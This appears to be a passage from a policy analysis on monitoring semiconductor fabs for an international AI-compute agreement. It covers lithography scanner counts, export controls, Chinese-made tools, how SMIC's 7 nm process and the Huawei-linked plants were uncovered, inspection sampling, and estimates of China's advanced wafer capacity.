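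| Wafers a month at 7 nm | Scanners, best case | Scanners, middle case | Scanners, SemiAnalysis ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 37 | 100 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, so a count of scanners gives only a loose limit on a fab's output. If inspectors could read each machine's exposure count, measurements would replace most of the assumptions.

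The small production lines in the table are the main difficulty. A line that starts 5,000 wafers a month might need two to five scanners. If each wafer held 63 dies of the H100's size and 40 percent of them worked, the line would produce 126,000 working dies a month. If each die performed like Nvidia's 7 nm A100, one month's output would match about 39,000 H100s, and ten months' output would be enough for a 100-day training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

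### The machines already in China

The stock of DUV machines in China's fabs has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more, according to an estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The estimate presumably covers only immersion machines, since SMIC alone already had over a hundred DUV tools of all kinds by early 2023. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a similar total of more than 300 and reports that Chinese firms spent over $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. That would buy about 145 immersion scanners at the price of nearly $90 million that TrendForce (2026) gives. The first estimate implies at least 170 new machines, which roughly agrees with the spending figure, especially if many were cheaper models.

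A register that began with new sales would omit all of these scanners. Five scanners, enough for a complete 7 nm line, are about 1.5 percent of the 340, so even a register that listed 98 percent of the existing stock could omit a whole line. The owners would have to declare what they have, and inspectors would compare the declarations with ASML's and Nikon's files.

Most of the 340 machines probably make 28 nm chips and memory, but the same machines can also make 7 nm chips. SemiAnalysis warned in 2023 that Western governments did not know which processes the installed machines were running. If a fab switched some of them from 28 nm to 7 nm, tracking sales and shipments would not reveal the change.

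Scanners are only part of a production line. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told investors the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not be able to use it in 2026 because it lacked the supporting equipment. He did not say which machines were missing. A register that also covered coater tracks, etchers and measuring machines could show which scanners were part of a complete line.

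### Export controls and what they missed

The supplier states already monitor some sales to keep certain machines out of China. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019. The United States restricted a wide range of chip-making equipment in October 2022. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, and from 1 September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced DUV machines.

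The Dutch government has since tightened its rules. TrendForce reports that the government partly revoked licences for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i around the start of 2024. That September, it announced a licence requirement for two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which can make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. Many of ASML's sales to China remain legal, and China provided 19 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

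The United States may soon go further with the proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China. The act would also cut off servicing, spare parts and technical support for machines already owned by five named Chinese companies (SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC), according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have to adopt equivalent rules, or the United States would apply its own rules to their exports.

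In early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the MATCH Act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Senate text of the act would give allies 150 days, plus a possible 90-day waiver, and the House text would give them 240 days, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter hostile to the act. The Dutch government rejects the act as an intrusion on its own trade policy and prefers to decide licences case by case.

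One clause of the bill would create something like a machine register, by requiring American agencies to identify all the equipment and facilities the bill covers within 60 days of enactment. But the list would identify targets for sanctions, so Chinese fabs would have strong reason to keep their machines off it.

Machines have got past existing controls in several ways. The Netherlands announced its rules months before ASML's existing licences ran out, and buyers used the time to import more machines. The value of China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands rose tenfold in November 2023 (Wu, 2023). According to DIGITIMES, imports from Japan grew fastest in July 2023, when Japan's controls began, and in December 2023. Announcing a register long before it opened would encourage the same rush, unless the register also covered machines bought earlier.

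American rules also treat neighbouring buildings as separate plants. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs connected by an automated overhead track for moving wafers. One is on the American blacklist and makes advanced chips. The other officially runs only older processes and can import machines that serve both. SemiAnalysis doubts that the two are really separate, but it has no record of which wafers cross. The track alone is reason enough for a monitoring body to inspect both buildings as one fab.

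Spare parts are another gap. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to modify older ASML machines. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most machines in China but cannot fit controlled parts of American origin. If those parts arrive by other routes, they will not appear in ASML's service records or the export licences.

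A complete service ban would make a machine register harder to keep, because ASML's engineers would stop visiting and the company would lose track of which machines were running and where. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the machines would probably go to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. A government might accept that risk if it wants to stop Chinese production, but it would do better to keep the engineers in the fabs if it wants to count that production.

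### Chinese-made machines

A machine register built on Dutch, Japanese and American records does not include machines that China makes itself. Chinese firms already sell many kinds of chip-making machines, but the evidence that they can equip an advanced fab varies greatly by manufacturing step.

| Machine | What sources report | What anyone has shown in production |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | A prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light | No chips; the prototype has not exposed a wafer |
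| Immersion DUV scanner | About 5 machines in 2026, about 20 planned for 2027 | No published production wafers, speed or yield |
| Coater track | 28 nm capability, with work towards 14 nm | No evidence of use at 7 nm |
| Etching and deposition | Over 40 percent of Chinese purchases in 2025 | Large commercial sales; no published share at 7 nm |
| Measuring and inspection | 25 percent of Chinese purchases in 2025 | Commercial sales, mostly of unknown use |

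The EUV account comes from a December 2025 Reuters investigation. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, which reprints it, describes a prototype that fills nearly an entire factory floor and was built by a team that includes former ASML engineers. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* says the team reportedly used components from ASML's DUV and EUV systems. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China, so the EUV components must have arrived some other way.

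The light source appears to be a long way from production. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's machines. Another converts 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light but needs about 5.5 percent to be commercially viable. Beijing wants working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, ASML told Reuters that it took nearly two decades to perfect the technology.

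China is much closer to making its own DUV scanners. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed Shanghai manufacturer has begun making them for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters, citing one unnamed person, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna. "Mass production" overstates the output, which is five machines that the buyers will first use for testing. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* describes them as most likely working prototypes.

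There are other reasons for caution. SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025, which the Financial Times compared with a model ASML introduced in 2008. The state-owned firm SMEE announced a 28 nm scanner in 2023, but one of its shareholders later retracted a claim that the scanner was finished. Aishengna's machines depend on critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries have limited this year's output.

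In etching and deposition, by contrast, Chinese toolmakers are advancing quickly. Naura of Beijing became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA. China's industry association says that domestic machines made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, while the broker Bernstein puts the share at just over a quarter in 2026. The two estimates probably count different things, but both show the share rising from about a tenth or less in a few years. Chinese chipmakers adding capacity must now get at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. This progress matters for DUV-only production, because quadruple patterning replaces finer printing with extra deposition and etching.

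### How long foreign suppliers will matter

According to TrendForce, the bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years and cites a surge in patents on light sources and lasers. If that is right, supplier states may lose their leverage over 7 nm production around 2030. Capacity's *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly* argues that a home-built scanner would be close to the outcome that export controls were meant to prevent. The domestic purchasing rule guarantees buyers for the new machines even if the machines perform badly.

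The AI Futures Project is much more skeptical, forecasting a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. Both forecasts can be right, because a factory may produce 28 nm scanners for years before it makes one good enough for 7 nm. UBS itself considers Chinese EUV machines unlikely within a decade. In *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026), TrendForce also sees no near-term threat to ASML from Chinese DUV machines.

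The later date seems more plausible for machines that can compete with ASML's. Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market for immersion resist, and their lasers for this wavelength are generations behind what 28 nm immersion printing requires. A factory can assemble twenty scanners from Japanese parts, but that does not give China an independent supply.

However, a monitoring body has to count machines that are not yet competitive. Twenty machines a year would barely affect ASML, which ships about 130. But even at half the speed of the middle case above, those twenty could expose 27,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, provided they were accurate enough and the rest of the production line was in place. A state that did not care about cost could use them well before they made commercial sense. The machine register could develop a serious gap in the late 2020s, even if foreign suppliers kept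 most of the market into the 2030s.

For a while, foreign records would give indirect evidence of Chinese-made scanners. A Chinese scanner needs a coater track, and the best ones come from Tokyo Electron. If Japan reported every track it exported, a track with no registered scanner beside it would suggest that the fab had a Chinese one. Japanese shipments of scanner parts to Aishengna would give a rough upper limit on how many machines it could build. Both checks will weaken as Chinese firms learn to make the tracks and parts themselves. From then on, only Aishengna and its Chinese competitors could say how many scanners they had built and where the machines had gone, and Beijing would have to order them to report it.

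## Finding undeclared fabs and undeclared upgrades

If a state equipped a factory with scanners it had built itself and declared neither the factory nor the scanners, the factory would not appear in the machine register or the list of fabs. Outsiders would have to find the site, confirm that it is a fab, and determine which process it runs and how much it makes. Each step is usually harder than the one before, and evidence that settles one may not help with the next.

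### What outsiders can observe

| Evidence | Does the site exist? | Is it a fab? | Which process? | How much does it make? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, if the building is large | Often | Rarely | Floor area gives a loose upper limit |
| Power and water use | Yes, with the utility's records | Suggestive only | Rarely | Whether the plant is running, and large changes |
| Construction permits | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, as a plan | Planned capacity |
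| Hiring | Usually | Yes | Often, as a plan | No |
| Material purchases | Sometimes, from delivery addresses | Yes | Hints, such as resist for immersion scanners | Roughly, from blank wafers |
| Chip teardowns | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have seen the records |

These entries are judgements based on how fabs work. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often each sign is right.

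A large fab is relatively easy to find because it needs a wide clean-room hall, gas tanks, water treatment and an electrical substation, all of which appear on commercial satellite images. Electricity records alone could mislead because a data centre can use as much power as a fab. Gwern found a figure of 55–65 megawatts for one fab, about what a data centre with 60,000 H100s needs. An analyst would therefore also look for the gas tanks and waste-water plant that a data centre lacks.

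An upgrade leaves fewer traces than a new fab, because a 28 nm line and a 7 nm line without EUV can occupy buildings that look identical from above. Job advertisements help if they mention experience with finned transistors or multiple patterning, but they show what a company intends to do, which may be years ahead of what it can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and power records to confirm that a fab has shut down, and rates this as technically ready. That seems right, since a shutdown cuts power use to almost nothing, but switching processes in a running plant may change it too little to notice.

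Only an insider could settle all four points. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and list chip production among the subjects on which they could check claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes could still work if AI developers spread their computing over many small sites. A fab needs many specialists and outside contractors, so it should have at least as many potential informants as those sites.

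### How SMIC's 7 nm process came to light

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, never announced that it had begun making 7 nm chips. The first strong hint was a resignation letter that co-chief executive Liang Mong Song wrote in December 2020 and later withdrew. He said in it that his team of 2,000 had finished developing the process and could start trial production in April 2021. The letter circulated widely, according to Tech Wire Asia's *While the US gathers allies, China silently achieved semiconductor breakthrough*.

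MinerVa, a company that sells Bitcoin-mining machines, says SMIC began making its chip in July 2021. The product was on MinerVa's website by 22 September 2021. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, bought one of the chips on the open market and took it apart. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* described the result on 20 July 2022, about a year after production began and ten months after the product appeared online.

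In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, TechInsights said only that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology". In a later comparison, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, it confirmed the finding and reported many similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process.

Some specialists were unimpressed. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, wrote that the industry had long known customers were sending finished designs to SMIC for this process, and that most people in the industry considered it closer to 10 nm. TechInsights' early note partly supported him, finding that the logic cells had probably shrunk to 7 nm dimensions but the memory cells had not. This dispute would not matter under a 16/14 nm cut-off. Clarke's point about the known designs is more useful to a monitoring body, because it shows that leads existed well before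 the teardown. The teardown then provided physical evidence that another laboratory could check.

A teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but not which machines made it, as Abt explains for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. He expected SMIC's production to be very limited because 7 nm chips are difficult to make without EUV, whereas SemiAnalysis looked at the same chip and wrote of mass production. The two firms also used different names for the process, N+1 and N+2.

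Examining the chip could not settle the argument about how much SMIC was producing. The chip's area is 19.3 mm², so about 3,500 fit on one wafer by the dies-per-wafer formula. Each mining machine contains 360 chips, so one wafer could supply nearly ten machines. SMIC might have made only a few hundred wafers, enough for MinerVa to sell thousands of machines, or it might have been making far more chips for other customers.

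Yield and capacity were still in dispute a year later, after Huawei had released a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, mention commentators who put the yield at 10 percent. Their own sources in China gave a defect density of about 0.14, conventionally measured per square centimetre. A simple model then gives the share of dies without a defect:

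yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

The result is 87 percent for a 1 cm² phone chip. This excludes dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues admit their evidence is not conclusive.

For capacity, Patel and colleagues passed on a rumour of 50,000 wafers a month at SMIC's first 7 nm fab, which they could not validate, and thought 30,000 easily achievable. The lower figure matches what 15 scanners would produce if each exposed 165 wafers an hour and every wafer needed 60 exposures:

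(15 × 165 × 730) ÷ 60 ≈ 30,100

This assumes that the scanners never stop. At 75 percent uptime, the estimate falls to about 22,600. Combining the lowest capacity with the lowest yield gives the equivalent of 2,300 perfect wafers a month, while the highest capacity and yield give 43,500, nineteen times as many.

Such errors are large compared with the quantities a monitor would care about. The Next Web (2026) reports that Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI chips this year. If each die were as large as the H100's and 40 percent of the dies produced worked, SMIC would need about 5,300 wafers a month to meet that target. Assuming 100 rather than 75 percent uptime alone changes the capacity estimate by more than that.

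Teardowns have continued to reveal new processes. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reports TechInsights' finding that a newer Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, was made with an improved SMIC process. But TechInsights could examine both chips only because companies sold them to the public. It could not buy AI chips that a government made solely for a secret data centre.

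### How outsiders identified the Huawei-linked plants

Journalists and analysts found these plants in stages.

| Published | Finding | Main evidence | Delay | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A plant of the firm Pengxinwei (PXW) in Shenzhen | Bloomberg's reporting | Over seven months after construction began | Eventual process and output |
| August 2023 | At least two plants that Huawei had acquired and three under construction | An industry association's presentation | About a year after Huawei entered chip production | Process and output at each plant |
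| October 2024 | A bridge between two SMIC fabs, and unrestricted plants beside restricted ones | Images of the sites and a partial family tree of companies | Not known | Which wafers and machines cross |
| May 2025 | Three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen | Satellite images, visits and unnamed people | About three years after construction began | Whose plant was whose, and whether the chip line was running |

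The account of the PXW delay comes from a letter by five US senators, *Blackburn, Colleagues Call On President Biden To Oppose Huawei-Aligned Semiconductor Plant* (2022), which cites Bloomberg's evidence. The next year's warning came from the Semiconductor Industry Association in Washington. TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023) reports that neither the association nor Huawei responded to the report.

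Some of the best evidence came from contractors. Bloomberg found employees of several Taiwanese companies at the Shenzhen construction sites. Mobile World Live's *Taiwan companies aiding Huawei chip build up* reports that one supplier had announced on its website that it had won contracts to build chemical supply systems for PXW and another Huawei-linked firm, Pensun. A contract for a chipmaker's chemical system is much better evidence of what a large building will contain than a satellite image of it.

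The Guanlan case shows that good evidence of a factory's construction can leave it unclear whether the factory is producing chips. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites, according to the opening lines of its article as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. Its satellite images showed that the factories had gone up quickly since 2022. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) summarises the article as saying that Huawei's 7 nm line would not be fully operational for at least a year, while heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports, based on the same article, that the plant had already started.

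Tsai and Li then questioned in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* whether the Financial Times had identified the right plant. Their sources thought the supposed Huawei fab probably belonged to SwaySure, which focuses on memory. If so, the reporters had found a real fab but mistaken a memory plant for an advanced logic plant.

The sources also disagree about what other Huawei-linked firms make. Tsai and Li relay South Korean reports that at least five fabs in the network can make chips below 7 nm, and they list PXW, SwaySure and a Qingdao company called SiEn among the operators. TrendForce, drawing on US Commerce Department information, says PXW makes older logic chips, SwaySure makes memory and SiEn makes power chips. SemiAnalysis calls PXW an advanced logic producer. A register with a 16/14 nm cut-off could leave PXW out if TrendForce is right, but would have to include it if the other sources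 are.

SemiAnalysis' images are firmer evidence that the plants are close together. Pengjin, a gallium-nitride chip start-up, was building its clean room across the street from PXW, and Pensun had a new fab beside SMIC. Pengjin could still import most advanced machines when PXW could not. SemiAnalysis infers that such neighbours share equipment, and infers the same about the two SMIC fabs with the overhead track. The inference is reasonable, but no image shows a machine or wafer moving between the plants.

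A three-year delay is long for a monitoring body, because a fab can go from groundbreaking to volume production in about that time. Intelligence agencies have better images than newspapers and may well have known earlier. Still, the public record suggests that outsiders who start by finding a building should expect to need months or years to learn what it does.

### Why an upgrade is harder to see than a new fab

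The owner of a secret new fab has to clear land, connect power and water, hire contractors and bring in hundreds of machines. Moving part of an older fab to a newer process is harder to detect, because the owner has already done this work and the roof, staff traffic and chemical deliveries look the same as before.

A fab can also keep many of its machines when it upgrades. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that SMIC could use almost all of its 14 nm equipment for 7 nm. Patel and colleagues say that most machines for depositing, etching, cleaning and measuring at 7 nm could plausibly work on 28 nm chips, and that this allowed SMIC to import them for 28 nm and use them for 7 nm. They accuse SMIC of lying to its suppliers about this but publish no documents to prove it. TSMC's history supports the technical point, since it used the same ASML scanner series to raise its 7 nm output above 100,000 wafers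 a month.

The multiple patterning used in a newer process slows production and uses more material on each wafer. An outsider would have trouble detecting this in a plant that runs several processes, because its total output and material use also change when customers order different products. By the middle estimate given earlier, a line making 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm needs two immersion scanners, so a plant with twenty could keep the other eighteen on their usual work.

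An upgrade matters more if the fab was not already registered. If a registered 14 nm fab moved to 7 nm, inspectors might underestimate how powerful its chips were, but they would already be counting its wafers. A 28 nm fab's move to 14 nm or 7 nm would be much more serious, because a register with a 16/14 nm cut-off would not have included the fab and nobody would be counting its wafers.

SMIC's upgrade to 7 nm, which produced the MinerVa chip, was the less dangerous kind because the company already made 14 nm chips. If the register had used a 7 nm cut-off in 2021, the plant could have made covered chips for a year without being registered. A 16/14 nm cut-off would have put the plant on the register from the start.

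Moving from 28 nm is more difficult. Most companies would need years of development, many test wafers and new staff to switch to fins, all of which could lead to leaks. The greater risk is a company that already runs an advanced process in one building and owns older fabs elsewhere, because it could transfer both the recipe and the engineers. SMIC, TSMC, Samsung and Intel all fit this description.

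A monitoring body could reduce the risk without fully inspecting every 28 nm plant. Members could declare their older logic fabs that have immersion scanners and accept occasional visits to take a sample chip. Toolmakers' records would help identify these fabs. Owners would have to account for every wafer only if a sample contained advanced transistors.

### How far the evidence supports the claim that secret fabs are infeasible

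Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They think regulations and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt, and rate intelligence gathering on unregistered plants as highly feasible within a year. Because the supply chain is narrow, governments could probably prevent secret production for years by tracking critical parts of it, such as EUV machines. They add that other ways of making chips could become viable, especially if highly capable AI systems helped develop them.

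Koopmanschap and Barten rule out covert fabs for today's frontier AI chips more firmly. They expect this to hold for the coming years, but they cite no trial or known attempt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives spotting new fabs a "high" rating on the grounds that there are no technological hurdles, but calls its assessments preliminary best estimates.

These are all expert judgements, and they are not independent. Scher co-wrote two of the three works, and Koopmanschap and Barten built their framework on another of his papers. The measured evidence is much narrower, mainly the dates of satellite images and the dimensions of features on a few chips. The figures for SMIC's capacity and yield are outside estimates, and the MinerVa production date is a customer's own statement.

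Past cases support the experts' view that large undeclared plants can be found. Journalists using commercial satellite images and a few informants found several fabs whose operators did not publicly acknowledge any link to Huawei. Employees at those plants reportedly talked about who was running them. A government with spy satellites and intercepted communications should be able to do better than the journalists did.

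But those plants were a weak test of whether a search can find hidden fabs, because their owners had hidden a corporate relationship, not the factories. PXW and Pensun were registered companies with government shareholders, and their contractors advertised the work. There would be fewer leads if a state hid the factory itself. The record also includes only plants that somebody found, so we cannot use it to estimate how many a search would miss.

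Small production lines are a bigger concern than full-size fabs. Tsai and Li report that Huawei has ten research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, and that many analysts believe they are large enough for limited production. Such a complex is easy to see, so the uncertainty is about what happens inside. A handful of wafers would violate the strictest proposed limit.

The claim is therefore persuasive for a new plant that starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month, but much less so for a research line that starts a few hundred. It does not cover an older fab that upgrades its process. The research line and the older fab need inspectors, because better satellite images would not resolve either case.

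### False alarms and inspections on request

A search for secret advanced fabs would mostly turn up less advanced ones. The OECD counts 1,326 producing fabs, of which 48 are advanced, so an analyst who could recognise any fab from outside, but not its process, would find about 27 others for each advanced one. Even if further research ruled out 95 percent of those others, the rest would produce about 64 false alarms, more than the 48 advanced fabs.

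Inspectors could resolve these cases on a visit, if the agreement let members request one. Display factories would be the quickest to identify. They have large clean rooms and use many of the same gases as chip fabs, but they process sheets of glass that can be metres across, which an inspector would recognise on the production floor.

A memory fab takes longer to distinguish from a logic fab because both process 30-centimetre wafers, often on the same scanners. But most of a memory die is a grid of identical cells, which inspectors can recognise under a microscope. At the disputed plant in Guanlan, inspectors could have compared a few wafers from each line and looked up the building's owner. If they had found memory, they would still have had to check whether any of it was meant for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

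Older logic fabs are difficult to check because their list of machines may be consistent with making either 28 nm or 7 nm chips. Inspectors would have to choose wafers at random from across the plant, cut out small samples and look for fins with an electron microscope. By Baker's sampling formula, if five percent of the wafers were advanced, checking 45 would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If two percent were advanced, inspectors would need to check 114. The calculation assumes that they can choose from every carrier and that nobody removes wafers before they arrive, so short notice matters more here than at a display factory.

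The inspection should extend beyond a single building. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that some nuclear agreements also require states to declare certain non-nuclear sites, including neighbouring facilities, and admit inspectors to them. At SMIC's linked fabs, a team with access to both buildings could read the wafer codes at each end of the track and establish what moves between them. It would also help to compare buildings with their design plans, as the IAEA does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using this method to look for hidden rooms in data centres, and it would work in much the same way at a research complex with a small production line.

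The owner of a wrongly suspected plant, such as a 28 nm one, could show that the plant makes only flat transistors while revealing almost nothing about its process to rival chipmakers. The owner could let a laboratory that both sides trust examine the samples and report only whether it found fins, without passing on any dimensions or materials.

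## China as host and monitor of smaller producers

A laboratory needs a wafer to check for fins, and inspectors would need China's consent, as they would any host government's, to collect one from SMIC's linked fabs or the disputed plant in Guanlan. But China also funds, licenses and partly owns many of the firms concerned, so it could monitor them itself and report the results to an international body. It could also pressure small producers in other countries that want Chinese machines or minerals.

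As a host, Beijing would have to let inspectors in. As a monitor, it would have to know what its own firms are doing. As a seller, it would have to turn away customers who refuse to declare their plants. It could agree to one of these roles and refuse the others.

### The firms a Chinese monitor would cover

| Firm | Advanced logic today | Reported plans | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
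| SMIC | 14 nm and 7 nm | More 7 nm capacity, then 5 nm | State funds and state-owned companies |
| Hua Hong, including its Huali unit | None confirmed; makes 28 and 22 nm chips | Advanced logic | Shanghai's city government |
| PengXinWei (PXW) | None confirmed | Pilot lines | Government shareholders; linked to Huawei |
| Dongguan Guangmao Technologies | None confirmed | Pilot lines | Linked to Huawei |
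| TSMC's Nanjing fab | 16 nm | None for newer processes | TSMC |

SMIC comes first because it is the only Chinese company known to make 7 nm chips commercially. According to SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, SMIC has been expanding its advanced production in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The count of 26 fabs above includes only one SMIC plant, SN1 in Shanghai, so a monitor would first have to find out which of the company's other buildings have advanced lines.

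Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has mostly made older chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei, reports that central and regional authorities pressed it to move into advanced logic and that Huawei is giving it technical help. That help could shorten the years a company normally needs to master finned transistors. Hua Hong's 28 nm plants are therefore good candidates for the occasional wafer sampling proposed earlier to detect upgrades.

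PXW and Guangmao are building pilot lines, and some of the work at Huawei-linked firms like these aims at processes finer than 10 nm. A pilot line adds little to national capacity but could still break a strict limit. Accounts of SwaySure and SiEn conflict, so it is unclear how many other Huawei-linked firms belong in the table.

China's chip industry as a whole is unusually fragmented. The OECD finds that China is the only one of the nine economies with the most wafer capacity where the five largest firms hold less than half of that capacity. This makes monitoring more work because each company, whatever its size, needs its own declaration, confidentiality terms and audit of customer records.

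In Japan, the five largest firms have about 600,000 wafers of monthly capacity each, in 8-inch equivalents, while the other 68 average about 32,000. If every audit cost the same, auditing a given amount of capacity would cost about nineteen times as much at the small firms as at the large ones. Small firms hold a larger share of capacity in China, so more of its capacity would be expensive to audit.

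However, the OECD's finding covers every type of chip, including power and analog chips unrelated to AI. Advanced logic is much more concentrated, since SMIC and TSMC are the only companies known to make it in China. Fragmentation becomes a problem when inspectors look beyond declared advanced fabs to older plants that might upgrade and neighbouring plants that might share machines. New investment is also less scattered than existing plants. The OECD says that in each of the largest producing economies, fewer than six companies account for over 60 percent of planned expansion.

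There may also be fewer decision-makers than companies. SemiAnalysis argues that Huawei controls firms in chipmaking, equipment, materials and optics, some through companies not on American blacklists. An agreement could make Huawei responsible for every plant it controls, which would avoid many separate negotiations, but Huawei would first have to acknowledge its links to them.

### How many advanced wafers China makes

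The highest estimate of China's advanced capacity is more than eight times the lowest. The table converts the OECD's figure to 12-inch wafers so it can be compared with the others.

| Estimate | What it counts | Wafers a month | Future level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Output of 7 nm and 5 nm class chips | Under 20,000 | 100,000 within one to two years |
| SemiAnalysis, for 2025 | SMIC's capacity on advanced processes, from a model | About 50,000 | No figure |
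| UBS, for 2025 | "Advanced" fabs, apparently 28/22 nm and newer | 30,000–50,000 | 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |
| OECD, September 2025 | Capacity of fabs in China that can make logic below 20 nm | About 173,000 | No separate figure |

Nikkei's number is the lowest partly because it covers the narrowest range of processes. *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (Reuters via ARY News, 2026) also describes the number as output, whereas SemiAnalysis models capacity, which a fab may not fully use.

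Idle capacity is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If SMIC had capacity for 50,000 7 nm wafers and made fewer than 20,000, it would be using less than 40 percent of that capacity. Yet in July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described a shortage of 7 nm capacity. SemiAnalysis' "advanced" processes may include 14 nm, which would account for part of the gap. If they do not, one of the two estimates is probably wrong.

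UBS's range is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware treats it as China's existing capacity, but the bank's note describes "combined capacity expansion" of 30,000–50,000 wafers in 2025 and 50,000–60,000 in 2026. China would have to add at least 90,000 wafers in 2027 to reach the level UBS expects if those figures are totals, but no more than 80,000 if they are yearly additions. The second reading implies steadier growth and fits the word "expansion", but it would mean UBS gives no figure for China's current capacity.

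The OECD counts fabs by location, so its total for China includes TSMC's Nanjing plant, which TSMC designed to start 20,000 wafers a month at 16 nm. SMIC planned 35,000 for SN1, which brings the two plants to 55,000, about a third of the OECD's figure. The OECD also counts a fab's whole capacity for each type of chip it can make, even if only part of the plant makes that type. But only about two of the 48 advanced fabs in its data offer anything besides advanced logic, so this could explain the remainder only if both were very large and in China. Errors in the commercial data are at least as likely an explanation, and the OECD warns that its Chinese figures are unreliable.

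The targets are also hard to check. Nikkei reports that China wants to add another 500,000 wafers of monthly capacity by 2030, about a third of the world's current advanced logic capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun expected the company's capacity across all processes to grow by around 40,000 12-inch equivalents in 2026. At that pace, going from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers would take two years even if SMIC added no capacity for older chips. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants would have to supply much of the increase, and nobody has shown that they can make advanced chips in volume.

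SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and ran its plants at close to full capacity (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But SMIC no longer breaks down its sales by process, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came from 7 nm.

The difference between 20,000 and 50,000 wafers a month matters greatly to a monitoring body. If the extra 30,000 wafers carried dies of the H100's size and 40 percent of the dies worked, they would yield about 756,000 working dies a month. If those dies ran at the A100's speed, less than two months of output would be enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days. Outside estimates can show that China makes thousands of advanced wafers a month, but not whether it has broken a limit.

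### What Beijing controls

The Chinese government has much better means of finding the true figure because it part-owns the most important plant, SN1. After an investment round in 2020, SMIC held only 38.5 percent of the company that runs SN1, while two national chip funds held 37.6 percent and two Shanghai funds held the rest. Together these state investors have a majority stake, so they can ask how many wafers the plant starts.

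Subsidies also give the Chinese government leverage over chipmakers. SemiAnalysis says that China's advanced logic fabs would not be viable without them, and that Huawei received $30 billion in state funding in 2023. The government could make payment depend on accurate reports, checked by regular audits. Owners of new fabs must also apply for land, electricity and environmental approval, and each application describes what they intend to build.

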